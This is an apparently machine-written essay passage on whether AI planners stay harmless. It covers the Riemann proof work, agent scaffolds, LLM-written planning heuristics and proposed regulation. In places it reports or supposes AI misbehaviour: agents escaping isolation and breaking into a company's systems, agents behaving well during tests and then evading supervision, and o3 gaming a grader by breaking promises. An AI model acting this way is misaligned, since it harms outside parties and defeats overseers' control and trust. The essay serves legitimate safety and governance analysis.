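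This reasoning assumes that the planner draws on all possible plans. A language model that learned from human writing proposes plans like those that people write down, and for cancer these mostly involve laboratories and clinical trials. How much that helps depends on the difficulty of the aim. Let q be the share of proposals that gather power, s the chance that such a proposal works, and r the chance that an ordinary proposal works. The share of workable plans that gather power is then

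q s / ( q s + (1 − q) r )

Suppose only one in 1,000 of a model's proposals gathers power. For an easy goal, where ordinary proposals work half the time and power-gathering ones work 90% of the time, only 0.2% of the workable plans gather power. For a very hard goal, ordinary proposals might work once in 100,000 tries and power-gathering ones once in ten. Then 91% of the workable plans gather power, even though the model proposes them no more often. Nobody has measured these rates for a real goal. Much of the disagreement about planners that only report is about how many times more likely power-gathering plans are to work than ordinary ones on the tasks people care about.

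### Which tasks need agency?

Yudkowsky also expected danger because he thought harmless and harmful planning use the same skills. Just as a system that can drive red cars can also drive blue ones, a system that became excellent at searching for cancer treatments would also become good at searching for ways around the people in charge. As evidence, he noted that human brains have a region for vision but none for designing cars, and that people prove theorems with abilities that evolved for chipping stone axes and dealing with other people.

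In a comment on Arnold's dialogue, Ngo applied the argument to other goals. He replaced curing cancer with winning a chess game against a grandmaster, writing a poem as good as Shakespeare's, solving the Riemann hypothesis, founding a billion-dollar company, solving the alignment problem, and taking over the galaxy. The reasoning has the same form for each goal, but chess programs search through possible moves and harm nobody, so the argument proves too much unless there is a relevant difference between winning at chess and curing cancer. Ngo accepted the argument for taking over the galaxy, and asked where the line falls between the goals it applies to and those it doesn't, and why.

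He doubted that people were a good guide to the answer. To cure cancer, human researchers need a lot of agency, meaning roughly a readiness to pursue their own goals in the world. But evolution did little to adapt human brains to abstract thinking, which is one reason computers beat people at chess so easily. A system with less agency might also beat people at medical research.

Other commenters proposed that a task becomes dangerous when it is both difficult and closely connected to the outside world. Proving the Riemann hypothesis is difficult but isolated from the world. A company that sells a real product in an established industry has to outwit its competitors, and one commenter thought that being able to do this was close to being able to outwit people in general. Ngo asked why the threshold should be that level of difficulty rather than half or ten times as much. Another commenter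 wrote that even chess is unsafe for a powerful enough system, because it might drug the grandmaster.

Ngo agreed that a highly capable and highly agentic system would be dangerous on almost any task, but he asked how agentic the first system able to do a given task would have to be. He hoped that early research systems would be much better at science than at taking over the world, just as humans were better at building civilisations than at mathematics and came to dominate the planet without solving the Riemann hypothesis. On that view, one can test the argument by watching which hard problems AI solves first, and how.

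Yudkowsky had allowed for a similar case in 2021, in which a "shallow mind" proves a famous theorem slightly beyond human reach. It would memorise huge numbers of proof patterns by playing against itself and then search very deeply, without understanding mathematics as people do. But Ngo had in mind a system that understood mathematics more deeply than people and perhaps understood little else.

### The Riemann hypothesis as a test

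In *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Williams (2026) recalls a 2014 thought experiment by Nick Bostrom that made the Riemann hypothesis a standard example in AI safety. Someone asks an AI to prove the hypothesis, which concerns how the prime numbers are distributed, and the AI turns the solar system into computers to help with the calculation.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. The solar system was unaffected, so Ngo's 2022 guess was correct for the first system able to solve the problem.

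The way the system worked gives less support to the idea of a planner that only reports. Anthropic gave the most detailed account of such work in August 2026, after Claude attempted the same problem. An employee who was not a mathematician asked Claude to "take a real stab" at it. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. When the employee asked again, Claude spent a day and a half directing about 60 copies of itself. The copies ran 2,400 commands, wrote hundreds of Python scripts, made thousands of numerical checks and reviewed one another's arguments. They did not prove the hypothesis, but they raised the share of zeros known to lie on the line from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%. They also downloaded 54 papers from the internet to check that the result was new.

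This has all the parts of a planning loop. The copies proposed approaches, tested them, dropped the failures and tried again, with tools and an internet connection. The person contributed almost no mathematics, only messages such as "keep going" and "believe in yourself". These messages mattered because Claude at first doubted that it could make progress, and the second, successful attempt began only when a person asked for it. A system that had held on to the aim as Soares describes would not have needed to be asked.

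In another project in August 2026, Anthropic had a team of Claude agents translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check proofs. The agents worked largely on their own for eleven days. People occasionally commented on priorities, but the only mathematics they wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem. In September, Quanta Magazine reported that OpenAI's mathematicians had directed 10,000 autonomous agents to a solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about whether the equations for flowing fluids can break down.

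The Riemann proof relied on more human guidance. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the announcement, in which Alpöge describes months of work with Claude. He had Claude combine two ideas that had worked in a simplified setting and guided it to the corresponding situation in the real problem. Claude then supplied dozens of steps that astonished him.

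None of these systems is the shallow mind that Yudkowsky had allowed for, or the mathematics specialist that Ngo had imagined. Claude is a general-purpose model that also writes software and answers letters. Its mathematical ability came with many others, as the comparison with red and blue cars would predict, and this supports Yudkowsky's view that abilities are closely linked. But Claude has learned to prove theorems and has not yet tried to take over anything, which supports Ngo on the order of events.

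Yudkowsky took the proof as a serious warning. In a reaction that Mowshowitz quotes, he wrote that the methods should generalise to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test", including the improvement of AI. Williams considers the opposite possibility, that the skill does not extend far beyond mathematics and code, and that models able to solve the hardest problems in mathematics might still struggle to plan a wedding. METR found that models do worse where no program can check the result. This fits Williams's possibility, but it also fits Yudkowsky's claim, which covers only things one can test. Forecasters are a poor guide to what comes next, since a week before the proof was announced they expected one around 2035.

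### A proof that nobody can read

The Riemann proof is 17 million lines of Lean, which would fill about 60,000 pages, according to Landymore (2026) in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge himself expects most of it to turn out to be unnecessary. A researcher could not hope to find bad steps by reading it, the way Arnold's researcher reads plans. Yet within a day several independent checking programs had confirmed every step, and the organisations behind Lean and its main mathematics library declared "full confidence" in the proof.

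People can rely on such a proof because they only need to trust the checkers and understand the short final statement. The theorem is true even if a step in the middle is strange, as long as the step is valid. A checker that passes no bad proofs also avoids the problem in Arnold's example, where the researcher caught 99% of bad plans but a plan that passed still had only a 1% chance of being good. With such a checker, anything that passes is good, even if good answers are rare.

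A plan for curing cancer can't be checked the way a mathematical proof can. Chemists can make a proposed protein and measure how it folds, so a planner's suggestions about single molecules are nearly checkable. But the whole plan might involve money, politics and millions of patients, and the only complete test is to carry it out. People would have to judge its side effects before deciding to do so, and specifying everything they care about would take far more text than stating a theorem. Mathematics is therefore the most favourable case for a planner that only reports, and success there gives little reason to trust other kinds of plans.

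Even in mathematics, a checker verifies only the finished proof. A commenter on Armstrong's essay proposed a safer arrangement, a "Math Oracle" that would receive only axioms and a target statement, work in a sealed computing environment and reset after each problem. It would know too little about the outside world to plan against anyone. Claude, by contrast, knew a lot about the world from its training, and its copies in the August project ran commands while they searched and later downloaded papers to check that their result was new. Karnofsky's proposed tool would use a fixed set of data and send its results only to a screen. Developers can try to recreate those limits by running agents on closed computers, but isolation failed in July 2026, when agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into an outside company's systems.

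## How easily does a planning loop return, and can rules prevent it?

A developer can train a model without feedback from consequences, keep its tasks short or run it on closed computers. Another person who gets hold of the model, or who can merely send it questions, may still put it inside a planning loop. The usual way is to write a scaffold around it, which needs about five lines:

```
notes = goal
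repeat:
    action = model(notes + "Choose the next action, or write STOP.")
    if action is "STOP": end
    notes = notes + action + run(action)
```

The first line creates a running record and puts the goal in it, for example "find out why the shop's website is slow and fix it". The second repeats the lines that follow. The third sends the whole record to the language model and receives one action as text, such as a computer command. The fourth ends the loop when the model's reply marks the work as finished. The fifth carries out the action with `run` and adds the action and its result to the record, which goes back to the model on the next round.

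In the website example, the model might first ask for the server's log. The log shows that one database query takes nine seconds, so the model asks to see the query, rewrites it, loads the page again to time it, and writes STOP, all without any change to its weights.

The code supplies the goal, the action channel, the observations and the repetition. The model must supply the world model and the search, both within the third line. A programmer who doubts that the model will look ahead can add a few lines that have it name five possible actions, predict the result of each and score them. The scaffold that lifted a small Llama model above GPT-4o did something similar.

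The goal and the fourth line limit this loop, but a programmer could remove both limits by deleting that line and changing the goal to "make as much money as possible". The repetition also replaces a person who tells the model to continue. When Claude worked on the Riemann hypothesis in August 2026, an employee sent it messages such as "keep going", and a scaffold can send those too.

A five-line loop doesn't make a weak model competent. Agents still fail at long tasks because of planning errors and memory lapses, and the Salesforce agent that ran for ten days needed files, timers and worker models to keep track of its work. But a better model makes the loop work better without any change to the code.

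### Planners written by models

In a scaffold, the model makes every decision. A model can also write a conventional planning program once, which then runs without it. In *Thought of Search*, Katz, Kokel and colleagues (2024) had language models write two functions instead of plans. One listed the states that could follow from a given state, and the other checked whether a state met the goal. A standard search program did the rest. On four kinds of search problem, this gave the right answer every time after a few calls to the model. Rival methods, which used the model throughout the search, needed hundreds of thousands of calls and were much less accurate.

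People still had to give feedback when the functions were wrong, and the search had no guidance, so it could handle only small problems. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, addressed the lack of guidance by having models write heuristics. A heuristic is a quick estimate of how many actions remain before the goal, which a search program uses to decide which states to examine next. For each type of problem, a model wrote 25 heuristics in Python. The researchers tried them all on practice problems, kept the best one and tested it on much larger problems. In a block-stacking puzzle, the largest practice problem had 29 blocks and the largest test problem had 488. A bad heuristic could slow the search but couldn't produce an invalid plan, because the search program applied only permitted actions.

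The heuristics from DeepSeek R1 cost less than a dollar for each type of problem. They ran in a slow program built for teaching, yet they solved more problems than any of the traditional heuristics did in fast, highly optimised software. Most of the gain came from two of the eight problem types. In Sokoban, DeepSeek R1's heuristic solved 30 problems, fewer than the 43 solved by the best traditional heuristic.

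These heuristics each worked on one type of problem. In *LLM-Evolved Domain-Independent Heuristics for Symbolic AI Planning*, Gestrin and Seipp (2026) used models to produce heuristics for any problem. Three fairly cheap models repeatedly rewrote one another's programs, building on the best versions. A run of 320 rounds cost $16 to $33 on average, depending on how much the models reasoned. The best resulting heuristic beat 19 that researchers had developed over decades.

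The winning program was a variant of FF, a well-known heuristic from 2001. FF solves an easier version of the problem, in which no action undoes anything, and uses the cost of that solution as its estimate. The models had started from a heuristic with almost no information in it and had not been shown FF, so Gestrin and Seipp concluded that the models had memorised it. Two other evolved heuristics, which seem to be new, solved 333 and 306 problems, fewer than the 352 solved by the best traditional heuristic. Knowledge of planning theory therefore seems to have helped these models write a planner, and they might not have written their best program if that knowledge had been filtered out of their training.

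A program with a good enough heuristic doesn't need to search when it runs, because the work went into writing it. In *Property-Guided LLM Program Synthesis for Planning*, Pereira, Corrêa and Seipp (2026) wanted heuristics that let a program take any step that lowered the estimate and still reach the goal. When a heuristic failed, a checker showed the model the state where the program had got stuck. In one example, block 1 stood on block 2, block 3 stood on block 4, and the task was to swap the two upper blocks. The model's first heuristic gave this position an estimate of 4, but lifting either block raised the estimate to 5, so the program had no improving step. The final version took into account that each block was in the other's way and gave the starting position a 6, so lifting a block lowered the estimate. On average, a model needed between three and four attempts for each type of problem.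 Of 2,700 test runs, only one failed because the program had no improving step, although many ran out of time.

Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues (2026), in *LeanPlan*, turned to the harder task of finding the shortest possible plan. This requires a heuristic that never overestimates, and a few tests can't establish that for every problem. The researchers had a coding agent based on GPT-5.6 Sol write each heuristic together with a computer-checkable proof that it never overestimates. For a lift that delivers passengers, the agent's heuristic was

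estimate = 2W + R + F

W is the number of passengers waiting, R is the number on board, and F is the number of other floors where the lift still has to stop. Each waiting passenger needs two actions, getting in and getting out, while each passenger on board only has to get out. Suppose the lift is on floor 1 with one passenger on board, two more are waiting on floors 2 and 3, and all three want floor 5. The estimate is 2W + R + F = 4 + 1 + 3 = 8. The shortest plan also has eight actions: three trips, two boardings and three exits.

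The agent ran its own tests, tried about ten versions for each type of problem and decided when to stop. This took 70 minutes and cost $17 on average. A program then rechecked everything, because the agent's own report of success wasn't proof.

| What the model wrote | Study | Problems solved | Hand-built rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heuristic for one type of problem | Corrêa and colleagues | 373 of 720 | 324 |
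| Heuristic for any problem | Gestrin and Seipp | 368 of 720 | 352 |
| Heuristic that needs no search | Pereira and colleagues | 623 of 900 | 298 |
| Heuristic with a proof, for shortest plans | Pereira and colleagues | 281 of 900 | 221 |

The studies used different software and time limits, so only the figures within a row are comparable. The third row's comparison is with FF using a search. FF without a search solved only 30 of the 900 problems.

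All of these planners are narrow. Each works from a file in which a person has listed every possible action and its effects, and it can't plan any action that isn't listed. Nobody can write such a file for the whole world, so an open-ended planner needs another world model. In the five-line scaffold, the language model serves as one. The coding agent that wrote the lift heuristic was also running in an open-ended loop, so its researchers kept it in a closed environment.

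### Why tools become agents

A company could still sell a model as a tool that only advises and never add the loop. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer, argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that competition will make this plan fail, because an AI that acts is worth more and will become more intelligent than one that only advises.

People want to arrive at their destination, and directions are only a substitute. Waiting for a person also limits how fast a system can work. If people cause a share h of the delay in a process and the software becomes s times as fast, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

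1 / ( h + (1 − h) / s )

If people cause half the delay in a trading decision, making the software ten times as fast speeds up the decision by a factor of 1 / (0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8. No improvement in the software could more than double the speed. People may also make the results worse. In chess tournaments where people and programs play as teams, people at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch mistakes. Gwern writes that by about 2007, teams were increasingly losing because of human errors, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

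The argument about intelligence is that a system learns faster when it chooses what to look at. Suppose a chemist wants to find a material's melting point, to the nearest degree, between 0 and 1,000 degrees. Testing at random temperatures would take something like a thousand tests. A chemist who tests 500 first, then 250 or 750 depending on the result, and keeps halving the range, needs about ten. Gwern applies the same idea to choosing which examples to train on, how long to compute, which programs to consult and how to design the next network. A robot arm that learns from random movements may never see a successful grip, while one that repeats and varies its best attempts soon will. AlphaGo first learned to predict human moves, but it became superhuman only by playing against itself.

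Gwern adds a short proof that an agent can always match a tool, because it can choose to only answer. The proof assumes that the agent has had enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. It also compares only performance, so a tool could still be the better choice for someone who cares about safety.

*Tools want to become agents* makes a related point about planners that give advice. If someone asks a planner for the best way to use their resources, those resources include the planner itself, which may be the most powerful of them. The best plan may therefore be for its owner to let it act.

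Gwern's economic prediction has held up well. Companies now run agents for days at a time, and the length of tasks that models can finish has grown rapidly. Models also routinely make several of the choices on Gwern's list. Reasoning models vary how long they work on a question, and the agent that wrote the lift heuristic chose its own experiments.

The prediction about learning fits language models less well. They gained most of their broad knowledge by predicting a huge amount of text that people had selected, and developers added reinforcement learning afterwards. The models became generally capable before they became good at acting. Gwern's partial answer is that people with goals wrote the text, so a model that imitates it is already learning from agents. The possibility that a tool might plan and act on its own had seemed mostly theoretical to Gwern until GPT-3, which was trained only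 to predict text, proved good at playing the part of an agent.

If most of an agent's ability comes from prediction, a simple loop is enough to turn a predictor into a strong agent, which makes adding one very tempting. In that case, the loop could also stay in ordinary code, where people can read it.

### Agency in code that people can audit

Bengio's group relies on that possibility for Scientist AI, the predictor trained under consequence invariance. They say their guarantees don't prevent anyone from using the predictor inside an agentic system. They also expect to need some agency, for example for creative thought, and want it in explicit code that auditors can inspect, with the predictor's guardrail checking what the code does.

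The critique *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* concludes that the absence of goals in a deployed system is then "a governance commitment, not a property of the artifact". It argues that such guarantees place something dangerous outside a boundary, and that safety depends on keeping it there. For Scientist AI, the dangerous thing is a goal, and the boundary holds only while nobody writes a scaffold. No theorem about training can show that nobody ever will. The critique calls this unfinished work and says it doesn't refute the programme.

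The critic quotes the group as admitting, in a 2025 paper, that such a system "can easily be given goal-directedness through deployment scaffolding" and often imitates agents. The remark about imitation fits ordinary language models better than Scientist AI, whose labelled data are meant to prevent imitation. But in the 2026 paper, the group makes the same admission about scaffolding for the Scientist AI predictor itself.

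The group's earlier proof that guardrails limit the chance of harm holds only if the true theory of the world is among those the system considers. The critic argues that checking this in an open environment would mean checking that the system's world model is adequate, which is most of what people wanted from the proof.

The chess classifier with one added line showed the appeal of explicit code, since anyone could read its goal. A scaffold around the Scientist AI predictor would similarly go through a list of possible actions, discard those that the guardrail rejects and take the best of the rest. An auditor could read and change its goal, its list of harms and its risk threshold. The five-line scaffold around an ordinary language model is just as readable, but an auditor learns much less from it. The model chooses the action inside the third line, so an aim that reinforcement learning had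 put in its weights would not appear in the code. With an honest predictor, that line would return a probability, and the code would choose the action.

Moving agency into code is therefore an improvement if the predictor is honest, but it leaves open where the list of possible actions comes from. If a second learned model proposes them, its training could reintroduce hidden aims. Someone also has to audit the code. A company can open its scaffold to inspection, but a person running a copied or stolen predictor has no reason to, and could delete the guardrail.

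### Forbidding the most capable planners

If the absence of a loop depends on governance, the rules have to specify what they forbid. Michael Cohen, who also worked on the Scientist AI paper, argued in *Science* in 2024, together with Bengio and others, that governments should not permit the development of agents that would plan over long periods far better than people can.

Their reasoning resembles the case of the firm that found taking control worth 35 and building worth only 4.5. A capable agent with a distant goal gains by removing anyone who might stop it, so it may deceive people and resist their control if it gets the chance. Testing may not reveal this, because a test in the real world could itself cause irreversible harm, and an agent that recognises an artificial test can behave well until it ends. Cohen and his co-authors concluded that regulators should forbid such an agent if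 its training used enough resources to make dangerous abilities possible, without waiting for the agent to display them.

Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*, notes that the only specific measure they offer for this is the amount of computation used in training. Some existing rules use it too. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common estimate of the total is

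operations ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens, comes to about 3.6 × 10²⁵, which is above the line.

This measure is practical because few organisations can afford so much computation, and regulators can estimate it before the system exists. But adding a scaffold doesn't change it. Osogami points out that much of an agent's planning ability comes from computation during use, when it may search through many possible actions. Limiting that computation would also be hard. Several people can run copies in parallel, one run can store results for another, and a developer can train a model to do in one step what it first found by a long search. Leela's policy network learned chess in a similar way.

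A ban on planning agents would also need to define when a model becomes one. A predictor without a scaffold isn't an agent, but the five-line program turns it into one after its developers have finished training it, so the ban would have to cover what people do with models as well as what laboratories train.

### Counting actions

Osogami instead proposes limiting how many actions an agent may take before a person has to intervene. A regulator would allow T actions in a row only after seeing enough evidence that every sequence of T − 1 actions has a very low risk. Developers would submit a list of the permitted actions, the proposed limit and the evidence for it. They could count only actions that affect the outside world, such as commands and payments, not the agent's internal reasoning. Unlike many technical safety methods, the approach doesn't require anyone to observe the state of the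 whole world. Osogami accepts that it would slow the growth of AI autonomy and says this is intentional.

Unlike training computation, this count changes when someone adds a scaffold. But it has to include teams. In the August attempt on the Riemann hypothesis, about 60 copies of Claude ran 2,400 commands, an average of 40 each. A limit of 100 actions per agent would have let the average copy finish, while the same limit for the whole team would have stopped the project almost at once. Osogami proposes counting the combined actions of cooperating agents, but has no solution for agents that cooperate without anyone arranging it.

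A single action can also start a long process. If "run this program" counts as one action, an agent can write a scaffold or a planner of its own and run it, using only one step of its allowance. Under Osogami's rule, nobody should deploy an agent whose permitted actions are too open-ended to check one by one. Applied strictly, that would exclude most coding agents, which are among the most useful kinds.

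The step from T − 1 to T also assumes that risk grows gradually. An agent that needs 500 actions to escape supervision has reason to behave well at every limit up to 499, and each success would count as evidence for raising the limit. Osogami makes the same point about tests, warning that an agent may behave harmlessly until a chosen date. Human approval may also weaken as a safeguard. Gwern describes people who supervise automated systems losing the skill to check them and gradually becoming rubber stamps. An operator who approves another 100 actions with one click would offer little protection.

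### Limiting prediction

Rules that ban agents but allow predictors have another drawback. *LLMs as a planning overhang* argues that models used as tools, even harmless ones, build up an overhang, a stock of planning skill that will speed up agents once someone makes them. It predicts that researchers will build agents whatever the rules say, so it considers the opposite policy of speeding up work on agents and slowing down tools that plan, so that agents arrive while the stock is still small. That would be a dangerous gamble, but the concern is sound, because one person gains more by breaking the rule as the permitted predictors improve.

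Another kind of rule would limit the stock itself. Laboratories could agree on a limit to how well their models may predict text, and raise it only after showing adequate safeguards. A common measure of prediction is perplexity:

perplexity = exp( −average of ln p )

Here p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, so lower perplexity means better prediction. If a model gave three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its perplexity would be 4, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time.

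OpenAI's finding that models get better at unwritten reasoning as they get better at predicting text gives this idea some support, because a limit on prediction might also slow the loss of readable reasoning. But perplexity measures the world model and not the planning loop, so a model has the same perplexity with or without a scaffold. The limit would also restrict a laboratory that only wanted to build an excellent predictor, the kind of system Bengio's group considers safest.

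Perplexity also doesn't measure abilities that models gain from being rewarded for results, and a laboratory could game it, for example by training on the test text.

The main objection for planning is that such a limit could push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning. A laboratory that had reached its limit on prediction could still improve its models by rewarding results, and customers would pay for the improvement. In the study of o3, more reinforcement learning made the model much more likely to break a promise when it believed the grader would reward that. A rule meant to keep AI within human control could therefore encourage developers to train goals into the weights, where auditors can't read them. Combining a limit on prediction with Osogami's limit on unsupervised actions would cover some of what each misses. Neither would do much about a person running a published model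 at home in a five-line scaffold.
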